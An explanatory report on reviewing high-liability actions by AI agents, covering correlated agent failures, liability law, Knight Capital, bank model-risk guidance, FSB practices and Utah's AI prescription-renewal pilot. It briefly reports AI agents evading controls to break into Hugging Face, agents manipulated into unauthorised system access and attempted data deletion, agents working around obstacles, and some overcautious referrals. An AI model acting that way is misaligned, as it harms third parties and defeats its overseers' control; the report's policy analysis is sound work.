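# Who should review high-liability actions by AI agents: internal sign-off, outside auditors, regulators and courts

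## What is reviewed, when, and by whom

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's AI agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four attorneys general acting on their own, all of which began after the damage was done.

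Regulated trades have long required a named banker, doctor or engineer to sign for work and be accountable for it. Companies now give some of the same work to software that acts by itself, faster than any signatory can, and its mistakes can affect people who never dealt with the company. Whether a signature inside the firm is still enough, and who else should review the work if it is not, depends first on what there is to review.

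### One wrong transfer, and forty banks

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software or other tools, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), the user sets the goal and the agent works out how to achieve it. The agent may recruit other AI systems to help, and it deals directly with outside systems, for instance by making a payment. A high-liability action is one that could leave someone legally answerable for large losses or serious injury. It can be as simple as changing the account number on an invoice. Systemic impact is harm that spreads beyond the parties to an action, because many organisations depend on one system or because many agents fail in the same way.

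An AI agent that pays invoices for a bank's business customers might misread a notice about a changed account number and send £50,000 to the wrong account. The bank's staff would notice, ask the receiving bank to return the money, and cover any that isn't recovered, and few other people would hear about the error.

Now suppose forty banks run agents on the same model, the developer updates the model overnight, and all forty agents misread such notices the next morning. If each agent sends 200 wrong transfers of £50,000, £400 million is in the wrong accounts by lunchtime. Banks that would normally help trace one another's errors are busy tracing their own, and businesses still waiting for their money cannot pay wages or suppliers.

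The average number of failures is the same whether the agents' faults are independent or shared. If forty banks each use an agent with a 1% chance of failing on a given day, the average is 0.4 failures a day in either case. But all forty fail on the same day about once every hundred days if they share one fault, and essentially never if the faults are independent, because the probability is then 0.01 to the fortieth power. A bank that tests only its own agent cannot distinguish the two cases, because it finds a 1% failure rate in both.

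Real models do seem to share faults to some degree. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They set aside the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and measured how far the remainders moved together. The remainders were correlated, more strongly so for pairs of more capable models. If σ² is the variance of one agent's remainder, ρ the average correlation between agents and N the number of agents, the variance of the average remainder is

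(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents reduces the part of the variance divided by N, but not ρσ². In these tests σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so forty such agents would still have about half the variance of a single agent, and roughly twenty times the variance of forty independent agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) derives a similar lower limit on variance for agents that share one foundation model, a large general model on which developers build many products.

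Agreement between agents is not harmful in itself. In market simulations by Ross and colleagues, prices tracked true value better as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The result reversed when every agent read the same commentary, which falsely stated that the fair-value figure they had been shown was 25–30% too high and that they should trade on a lower one. With only language models trading, the pricing error then reached five to seven times the baseline. The simulations covered only trading, and the researchers leave open whether other fields behave the same way. The forty-bank scenario is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured it. Reed and colleagues describe a related risk, which they call infrastructure concentration. Many firms rely on a few cloud and model providers, so an outage at one provider stops agents that were working properly.

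### What a stranger can claim

The bank's customer has a contract with the bank, and the bank has one with the agent's supplier. A subcontractor two steps down the chain, unpaid because somebody else went unpaid, has no contract with either. Where no contract provides for such a stranger, the common law supplies a remedy "if at all", according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The starting point in English law is that whoever suffers a loss that is nobody's fault must bear it, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, which summarises the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The subcontractor therefore needs a legal basis for moving the loss to someone else.

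Negligence is the most general basis for liability. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused foreseeable harm. Whittaker reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Taskforce considers a careless user likely to be liable, along with the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is mostly not liable for uses it could not foresee. Nobody is liable for an agent's actions as an employer is for an employee's, because the agent is not a legal person.

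Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out a further obstacle in American law, which imposes no general duty to take care to avoid causing purely financial loss. This matters a good deal for payments, because a subcontractor who has lost only money may have no negligence claim, however careless the developer was. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty not to carelessly release agents that might commit fraud or similar wrongs. That duty probably still would not cover an accidental misreading of an account number.

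Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes, and the victim does not have to prove carelessness. For software, the rule protects victims less than its name suggests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how American courts have moved back towards negligence for design defects, and Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, notes that most harmful AI outputs count as design defects because they stem from training.

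A firm answers to the state for breaching a regulatory duty, even if the breach injures nobody. Reed and colleagues distinguish duties to take care from duties to achieve an outcome, which data protection law and UK financial regulation impose. A firm that breaches an outcome duty can't excuse itself by saying that a machine made the decision. The Dutch tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate after its automated scoring marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The Dutch data protection authority rejected that argument. In practice, regulators are more lenient with firms that followed official guidance, and Reed and colleagues think the real standard is closer to due diligence than to a guarantee. Fines go to the state, so the subcontractor receives money only if the law also gives victims a claim or lets the regulator order redress.

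These gaps affect how much checking a firm pays for. Herbosch's economic baseline is that a company may skip a safety measure if it costs more than the claims the company expects to pay. Suppose the £400 million morning has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is £4 million a year, so a check that would prevent it for £1 million a year is worth having. But if only £20 million of claims would succeed against the developer, its expected bill is £200,000 a year, and on money alone it will skip the check.

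Heavier liability does not fully solve this problem. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than a trillion dollars in assets that must choose between a release with a 1% chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage and a more profitable one with a 1% chance of causing five trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt it, so under strict liability it has no financial reason to pick the safer release. A negligence rule works better here, since extra care might persuade a jury to clear the company. But any liability rule can penalize a developer for investigating its own model's dangers, because the investigation produces evidence for future claimants. Reed and colleagues see the same problem in regulation, where a firm that monitors little can plead ignorance.

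Firms care about ethics and reputation as well as damages, as Herbosch accepts, and Ramakrishnan cites research in which bad publicity from lawsuits deterred companies more than the payouts did. But a stranger can't rely much on a firm's concern for its reputation. Even Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence law for most of the article, ends by calling for government bodies or neutral experts to check developers before harm occurs.

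### Before, during and after

Review can take place at three stages. Approval comes before an action or a deployment, monitoring happens while the agent works, and an incident investigation establishes what happened and why after something has gone wrong. For the payment agent, approval might mean that someone tests it on old invoices and bars it from paying a new account more than £10,000 without asking. Monitoring might mean an alarm that halts all payments when changes to account numbers suddenly increase.

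An agent may not behave in use as it did in testing, and an approval becomes outdated when the developer changes the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. It combines periodic in-depth reviews with new ones after a major release or incident, and with automated monitoring in between. Monitoring can also fail because, as Reed and colleagues warn, training may reward an agent for finding ways around obstacles to its goal.

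An investigation depends on the records the firm kept at the time. If the bank stored no logs in March, nobody can reconstruct the March payments in July. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) say in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Public incident databases seldom hold these, because reporting is voluntary and the material is often sensitive. The investigator also can't rely on the agent's own explanation, which will be plausible but may be unrelated to the real cause.

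An outsider could in principle take part at any of these moments, but agents act too fast for most single actions to be approved one by one. Suppose the payment agent makes 10,000 transfers a day and a careful person needs three minutes to check each. Checking them all would take 500 hours a day, or more than sixty full-time reviewers for one agent and about 2,500 for the forty banks. Each payment would also wait in a queue, which would defeat the purpose of the agent. The Hugging Face intrusion posed the same problem on a larger scale. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over six days, and that some 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. No outside body could have read that traffic as it happened and ruled on each step. OpenAI concluded that safeguards must work as fast as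 the agents do.

Hiring the sixty reviewers might not help much, because people who approve a machine's suggestions all day tend to start rubber-stamping them. Reed and colleagues note this risk even where a human formally makes every decision.

An outside body can still approve actions that are rare, slow and hard to reverse, such as an agent's first connection to a national payment system. For other actions, outsiders mostly review how the agent and its safeguards work, what it may do without asking, and what happened when it failed. They should also review management. Nguyen and colleagues argue that investigators who start from the model's strange behaviour risk making the company's defence for it, because people chose the goals, the safeguards and when to stop. In the case of the forty banks, an investigator would want to know who approved the overnight update and who decided to send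 it to all forty at once.

### Six questions for any reviewer

Internal sign-off is approval of an action or system by a named person inside the firm that benefits from it. External review is examination by people whom the firm does not employ. That covers a great deal, from a consultant whom the firm hired last week to a state inspector with a warrant, so the word "external" says little about how far to trust the result. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers who open non-public information to outside assessors can still influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. (Several of these authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have a stake in the market they propose. The observation is not flattering to that market, which makes it easier to credit.)

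Six questions bring out the differences between one reviewer and another:

1. Who chooses the reviewer? A firm with a free choice can shop around for a lenient one.
2. Who pays? A reviewer who lives on the firm's fees has a reason to keep the client happy.
3. Who sets the scope? An honest reviewer with a narrow brief can truthfully report that all is well. A review of one bank's agent would miss the fact that thirty-nine others share its model.
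4. What may the reviewer see? Access runs from the public product up to the model's internals, training records, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. With little access, the reviewer has to take the company's word.
5. Who controls publication? Some redaction is legitimate, since a full report may contain trade secrets or a guide for attackers. It matters who holds the pen, and whether a regulator gets the complete text.
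6. What follows from a bad finding? The answer may be nothing, a promise to improve, a fine, or an order to switch the agent off.

"Regulator-grade review" has no settled legal meaning. This report uses it to mean review with a legal right of access, a scope that the reviewed firm cannot set, and the power to order or trigger correction. The definition does not specify who chooses the reviewer, who pays or who publishes. A private body given these powers by statute could meet it, but a public agency that can only request documents would not.

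Most of the six questions test independence of interest, which means that the reviewer neither gains nor loses by what it finds. Independence of error is different and means that the reviewer does not tend to miss the same things as the party it checks. Suppose the payment agent gets one transfer in a thousand wrong and a checker overlooks one wrong transfer in ten. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, one wrong transfer in ten thousand gets through. If the same confusing notices mislead both, the checker catches few of the agent's errors and the figure stays close to one in a thousand.

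A reviewer with no financial stake can still fall into this trap by using a similar AI model to check the work. Buying that model from a different company may not be enough. In the trading tests by Ross and colleagues, a shared provider did not significantly predict how closely two models' remainders moved together, but capability did. A colleague at the bank who phones the supplier to confirm the new account number has an obvious interest in the bank's success, but also has a good chance of catching what the model missed.

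## Banks and trading firms: sign-off inside the firm, examined by a supervisor

Trading firms let software act on its own years before anyone built agents on language models. By 2012, US law required brokers to put automatic limits on such software, have their own staff review those limits, and have the chief executive certify them every year. Knight Capital, a brokerage in New Jersey, had taken most of these steps. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because a technician had missed one server when installing an update.

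Knight's software acted too fast for anyone to approve each action, and the people who had signed off on it had never examined the part that failed. The software followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent, but both problems could easily arise with an agent.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, settled its case against the firm. (Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.)

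Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Some of this went through a router, a program that filled a customer's order for, say, 1,000 shares by sending smaller orders to various exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's features, called Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter of the shares already traded to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The move broke Power Peg, but the fault went unnoticed because the feature was no longer in use.

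In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the on/off flag that had once activated Power Peg, and Knight meant to delete the old feature at the same time. Installation began on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

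When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders for shares the customers had already received. The router made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others without owning them. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

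Starting at about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of Knight staff, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position growing in an account that held trades Knight could not match to an order. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, lagged when trading was heavy, and could not stop the router. The system kept trading while the technology team looked for the fault. During the search, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there too.

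In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors buying or selling those stocks got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. But Knight itself bore the $460 million loss.

### What the chief executive signed

The SEC had adopted a rule to prevent this kind of accident less than two years earlier. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange to have automatic controls that stop bad orders before they reach the market. One control limits the money at risk, for each customer and for the whole firm, and blocks orders that would exceed the limit. Another blocks orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review at least once a year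 whether they work. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

Knight had controls in the systems that fed the router, but very few between the router and the market. It did not compare the orders leaving the router with those coming in, which would have exposed the fault almost immediately. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unmatched trades piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. If Knight's $6.65 billion of unwanted positions built up evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second. A working limit on that account would have tripped within the first second, and a firm-wide limit of $100 million in about 40 seconds, without anyone having to read an e-mail.

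Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate in March 2012. It stated that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The SEC treated this as a violation in itself. But the wording was a drafting error that the chief executive had not noticed, and correcting it would not have put a limit on the router.

The more serious problem was the quality of the internal reviews behind the signature. Before signing, the chief executive received a report on these reviews, with certifications from eight senior employees who all believed that Knight complied. A supervisory control group had carried out the reviews in consultation with the business and technology units, and a senior member of the relevant business unit had to approve its work. The reviewers relied on a written description of Knight's systems that still omitted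 important ones, and the chief executive had been told this. An earlier assessment, in 2011, had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they functioned. Neither that assessment nor the later reviews, on which all nine signatories relied, considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

Knight also had a chance to find the gap. In October 2011 one of its trading desks left test data in a system after a weekend drill, and on Monday morning the system used that data to quote prices to the market. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system and added a line to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

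Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule. That was less than 3% of what the accident had already cost the firm. Nobody at Knight stood to gain from a router that bought high and sold low for 45 minutes, yet several rounds of reviewers overlooked the danger. In the terms introduced earlier, they lacked independence of error at least as much as independence of interest. Insiders surely do sometimes overlook dangers mainly because their employer profits from them, and Knight may well have spent too little on controls for that reason.

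### How much a second reviewer adds

According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. How much a second check helps depends on how often each reviewer misses a fault and whether they tend to miss the same ones.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fault with probability m. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability m². If their misses have correlation r, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the reviewers always miss the same faults, both miss it with probability

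m² + r·m(1 − m)

A miss is a yes-or-no event, so its variance is m(1 − m). Multiplying that by r gives the covariance, which is how far the rate of joint misses exceeds the rate expected by chance.

If each reviewer misses 20% of faults (m = 0.2) and their misses are unrelated, two reviewers let 4% of faults through. If their misses are correlated at r = 0.5, they let 12% through. At r = 1 they let 20% through, the same as one reviewer alone, so the firm gains nothing by paying for a second.

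The 12% means that the second reviewer misses 60% of the faults that got past the first, despite missing only 20% of faults overall. The firm would therefore be no worse off replacing the second reviewer with an outsider who missed 60% of all faults, if the outsider's misses were unrelated to the first reviewer's. Training the existing pair helps, but if both halve their miss rate to 10% and r stays at 0.5, 5.5% of faults still get through, more than the 4% for two untrained reviewers with unrelated misses.

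These figures are illustrations, and in practice r is unlikely to reach zero even when the reviewers are strangers, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose every reviewer catches the obvious half of all faults and misses 40% of the rest. The average miss rate is still 20%, but both reviewers miss 8% of all faults, which makes r 0.25. Hiring one of them from outside the firm would not change this, because the hard faults are hard for outsiders too.

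Colleagues have further reasons to miss the same things, and Knight's reviews show several of them. Reviewers worked from the same incomplete list of systems. They mostly asked whether each existing control worked, so they were unlikely to discover that one was missing. Staff disagreed on whether some written procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to note that they existed. The units under review helped with the reviews. Knight had also documented its first assessment too poorly for later reviewers to see what it had left out, so they could easily assume that someone had already dealt with the router.

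Shared assumptions would hardly have affected a review of the installation, because a second technician only had to check whether the new code was on each of the eight servers. But a second compliance officer would probably have overlooked the missing limits just as the first did. A second reviewer from inside the firm is good at catching slips but much worse at catching something that everyone in the firm takes for granted.

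### How banks check their models

Banks have a more elaborate system of internal review than Knight did, built around the models they use to estimate risks and prices. Two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), described it in April 2011 in their joint *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers know as SR 11-7. The guidance defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates.

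When a bank builds a model to predict how many mortgage borrowers will default, the developers state what the model is for, choose the data, build the model and test it. A separate validation team then examines their work. Its members should generally have no part in building or using the model, and no stake in whether it passes. They judge whether the design makes sense and whether the model keeps performing well in use. They also compare its forecasts with actual defaults from a period the developers did not use to build it. If the developers used only years of rising house prices, a test on a year of falling prices should reveal the problem. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year. The Federal Reserve also stressed the value of validation in good times, when banks' estimates of risk tend to become too optimistic.

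Internal audit, another separate group within the bank, assesses whether the whole arrangement works. It might pick ten models and check whether the bank acted after the validators objected. Government examiners, the only people in the process whom the bank does not employ, then use the guidance to judge how well the bank manages its models.

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve defines as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with the lending desk's profits has the wrong incentives, one who can't follow the mathematics lacks competence, and one whose findings the head of lending can ignore lacks influence. Knight's control group had limited influence because it needed a business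 manager's approval for its reviews of that manager's own unit.

Effective challenge is a demanding standard, but it doesn't require a validator's errors to be independent of the developers' errors. A validator can be honest, expert and powerful and still have learned from the same textbooks as the developers. The guidance comes closest to addressing this problem when it suggests comparing a model with alternatives.

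### The 2026 guidance leaves agents out

On 17 April 2026 the two supervisors and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and the main elements of validation but is looser in several ways.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
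| Frequency of review | At least once a year for each model | Depends on the model and its use |
| Validators | Generally staff with no role in the model and no stake in the result | Rigour counts for more than where the validators sit in the organisation |
| Internal audit | Should assess the whole framework | Evaluates the framework at banks that include audit in it |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

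A smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models may still find the guidance relevant. Failing to follow SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism" for a bank of any size, but examiners can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". An examiner who finds that nobody has validated an important model must therefore argue that the omission is unsafe, not just that the bank ignored the guidance.

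The supervisors say the revision reflects fifteen years of experience and industry feedback, and that banks differ too much for uniform practices. Knight's experience gives this view some support, because its staff spent a great deal of time correcting a document the rule required and little on what might break. But validators need influence to provide effective challenge, and some of their influence over a profitable lending desk presumably came from being able to say that the examiners would object. That threat is weaker under SR 26-2, so validators depend more on their own managers' backing.

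In a footnote to SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It says each bank should use its own risk management to decide what controls these models need. Other kinds of AI remain covered. The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, which probably includes Knight's router. It is a little odd that the guidance covers a bank's statistical model for predicting late payments but not an agent that makes the payments.

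That gap may be temporary. Leung (2026), in *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7*, reports that the agencies will ask the public for information on the risks of AI models. One good reason to wait is that standard validation methods do not transfer easily to agents. Validators can compare a forecast of 300 defaults with the number that occurred. With a payment agent, they would also have to judge the steps it took, such as which records it opened and whom it contacted, even when the money arrived in the right place.

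Examiners are also much better placed than a bank's own validators to notice that many banks rely on the same supplier, because that requires comparing banks. Many banks buy their models, and the Federal Reserve expects them to validate what they buy, though it accepts that sellers may withhold the code, data or methods. In the earlier example of forty banks whose agents run on one developer's model, forty validation teams would separately test a model whose workings none of them could inspect. SR 26-2 advises each bank to look for assumptions, data and methods that several of its own models share, but this would not show a bank that the other thirty-nine had the same supplier.

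### Approval points for agents

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, has been more specific about agents. On 10 June 2026 it published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft of twelve recommended practices. Financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

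The draft warns that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake in any of them. It might act without permission, and the action may be difficult or impossible to undo. Since staff can't watch every decision as it happens, the Financial Stability Board recommends deciding in advance when an agent must stop and ask. A firm would list the actions that an agent may never take and those that need a person's approval, including high-risk actions and any step beyond the agent's original task. For payments, the board suggests human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, an audit trail, and limits on direct access to payment systems. Firms should also be able to halt an agent, and should assign people who did not build it to monitor it.

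A threshold for single payments can miss losses that build up over many small transactions, as Knight's did. The router made 4 million trades for about 397 million shares, or roughly 100 shares a trade, so no individual trade would have looked large enough to need approval. Similarly, an agent that must ask before paying more than £10,000 could send £50,000 in five instalments, or send 5,000 wrong payments of £9,000 each. The firm also needs a cap on the running total, like the one the market access rule requires for brokers.

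The two-reviewer formula applies to dual authorisation. If two employees approve a payment from the same summary, written by the agent, a misleading summary is likely to fool both, and r is high. It falls if one of them works from the original invoice instead. The Financial Stability Board makes a related point about testing, that comparison with a second model is most helpful if that model uses different data or methods. Because approvers may stop paying attention, the board also advises firms to investigate staff who consistently approve whatever an agent recommends, and to reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions. Experimenters have studied the separate question of whether people, including doctors, can check a machine well for hours on end.

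Some banks have started to certify individual agents, which is a new form of internal sign-off. A bank reviews an agent, approves it for certain uses and records those limits in an inventory. The approval becomes outdated when the model changes, and the consultation draft notes that suppliers may change the model in a product without adequate notice.

The draft mostly relies on the "three lines of defence" to check a firm's own use of AI. In this arrangement, common in finance, the business unit manages its risks, a separate risk function oversees it, and an independent assurance function such as internal audit examines both. The draft mentions outside auditors mainly for AI suppliers. Under the draft, firms should negotiate contractual rights to information and audit, and may use independent auditors or pooled audits, in which several customers share one audit of the same supplier. Pooling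 suits the case of the forty banks, since one auditor could examine the shared model for all of them, perhaps with more access than any one bank could negotiate. But the audit depends on a contract, and a supplier with few competitors may refuse to grant the rights. The Financial Stability Board can then only suggest tighter controls or not using the product.

The final version came out on 15 October 2026, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). It still has twelve practices but adds material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. It also describes a large life insurer that tested its agents and found they could be manipulated into trying to enter systems without authorisation. One agent tried to delete data files. The practices remain voluntary. When the Financial Stability Board (2026) opened the consultation, it said it had not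 designed them for the risks that had recently emerged from frontier AI models, though some would help.

### What insiders do better, and where they fall short

Internal review is still worth having after Knight, because only insiders could have done much of the work that could have saved the firm. Outsiders would have had little reason to ask about a feature that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, let alone about a reused flag. Knight's own programmers had chosen the flag and knew what it used to activate.

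Insiders are also there when something goes wrong. Knight had 89 minutes between the first warning e-mail and the opening of the market, and then lost an average of about $10 million a minute while the router ran. The SEC published its findings more than fourteen months later. An outside reviewer can insist beforehand on an automatic limit and a rule for when to disconnect a system, but someone inside the firm has to act on them.

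Another argument for internal sign-off is that it leaves no doubt about who is responsible. If a public body approved each update to a bank's agents, the bank's managers could point to that approval whenever an update failed. The Financial Stability Board holds that firms and individuals remain accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring. A signature encourages care if the signer has a realistic way to find out whether the statement is true. Knight's chief executive had a report from eight colleagues, but they had all made the same mistake.

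Internal review is weakest on the risks that a firm imposes on others. Brokers must control their market access partly to protect other traders and the stability of the market, but a broker's staff see only their own firm's systems. Forty banks could each validate their own agent well and still not discover that all forty agents would fail at the same time. A supervisor can compare the forty banks' reports if it asks for them and its examinations cover agents.

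The SEC's settlement with Knight shows how a regulator can combine inside knowledge with outside authority. Knight had to hire and pay an independent consultant to review its software development and its controls, but SEC staff could reject its choice, and the order set the scope of the review. The consultant had access to files and employees and sent the report to Knight and the SEC at the same time. Knight could propose alternatives to the recommendations, but if the two could not agree, it had to follow the consultant's recommendations. Knight could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC's permission, and the consultant could not take other work from Knight during the job or for two years afterward.

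The consultant's review comes close to regulator-grade review in access, scope and power to force corrections, even though a private firm could carry it out at Knight's expense. The order did not require anyone to publish the report, so other brokers with old code on their servers might never have learned what the consultant found. The SEC obtained these terms in a settlement over violations that had already happened. In the year before the accident, the market access rule left the reviewing to Knight, though a consultant with the same powers might have asked then what would stop the router.

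## Doctors and other approvers: how much a human signature checks

Knight's chief executive signed once a year for a whole firm. A doctor who renews a prescription signs for one patient and one drug, so the signature ought to reflect a closer look. Often it doesn't. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of renewal requests, with little review of recent blood tests or changes in the patient's health, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). (The Office concedes that precise national data are limited.)

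The memorandum concerns an AI agent that does the same job. Doctronic, a health technology company, launched it in Utah in January 2026 under an agreement that phases out prior approval by a doctor. The pilot has produced an unusually public record of what doctors object to when they check an agent's work.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though it is titled a draft. For twelve months, the state's licensing division would not enforce certain rules on unlicensed practice if Doctronic followed an agreed protocol. Federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene,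 as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The original list had 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It left out controlled substances and injections. The agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent compares the photograph with data from Surescripts, a network that has records of filled prescriptions. The agent then asks what the drug is for, whether it works and whether it has side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the renewal can go to the pharmacy.

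The agent must hand the case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the drug may be causing complications. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can also refer it to a doctor.

Under the original protocol, doctors approved every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients. In the second phase, covering the next 1,000 patients, they would review every renewal after the agent had issued it, and after that only 5–10% of renewals each month. But 250 patients across 192 drugs averages 1.3 patients per drug, so a drug for irregular heartbeat could have moved to the second phase after doctors had reviewed only renewals of other drugs, such as cholesterol pills. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently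 Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own, and the Office must approve the move.

Even 250 reviews without a serious error would not prove very much. If the agent made a serious error in a proportion p of cases, the chance of seeing none in 250 independent cases would be

(1 − p)²⁵⁰

If one in 83 renewals (1.2%) contained a serious error, the chance of a clean record would be about 5%, so the record is still barely compatible with that error rate. After 1,250 clean cases, the highest compatible rate by the same standard is about one in 420. Both calculations assume that the reviewing doctors notice every serious error.

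Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, including those that no doctor reads before they go out. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the unread renewals as approved "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". Under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. A pharmacist could not tell from the name on the label whether anyone had checked the prescription.

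The Office now requires companies in its programme to insure themselves or carry malpractice cover that explicitly includes AI. Doctronic's 2025 agreement has no such clause, but the company says its malpractice policy covers the AI system (Medical Economics, 2026). Its public terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the Office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and exempting renewals under the pilot from the cap.

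Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of renewals the agent accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, complaints, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm to patients it learns of. The Office can audit the company and end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The required figures do not include how long the doctors spent on each case.

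### What the doctors caught

Utah published results for the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* give the percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
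| First doctor wanted more information, but a second thought renewal appropriate | about 43 |
| Neither doctor thought renewal appropriate on the information gathered | about 22 |
| Agent handed the case over, and the doctor agreed it should | 193 |
| Agent handed the case over, and the doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

The 22 cases matter most for the later phases. They are 3% of the renewals the agent recommended, and a monthly sample of 5–10% would pick up one or two of them, after the patient had probably collected the pills. Most of the 22 may have been harmless. Doctors often disagree with one another, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that they agreed with the agent as often as with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that about three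 months into the pilot, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements it reported above "minor-to-moderate risk". But outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses.

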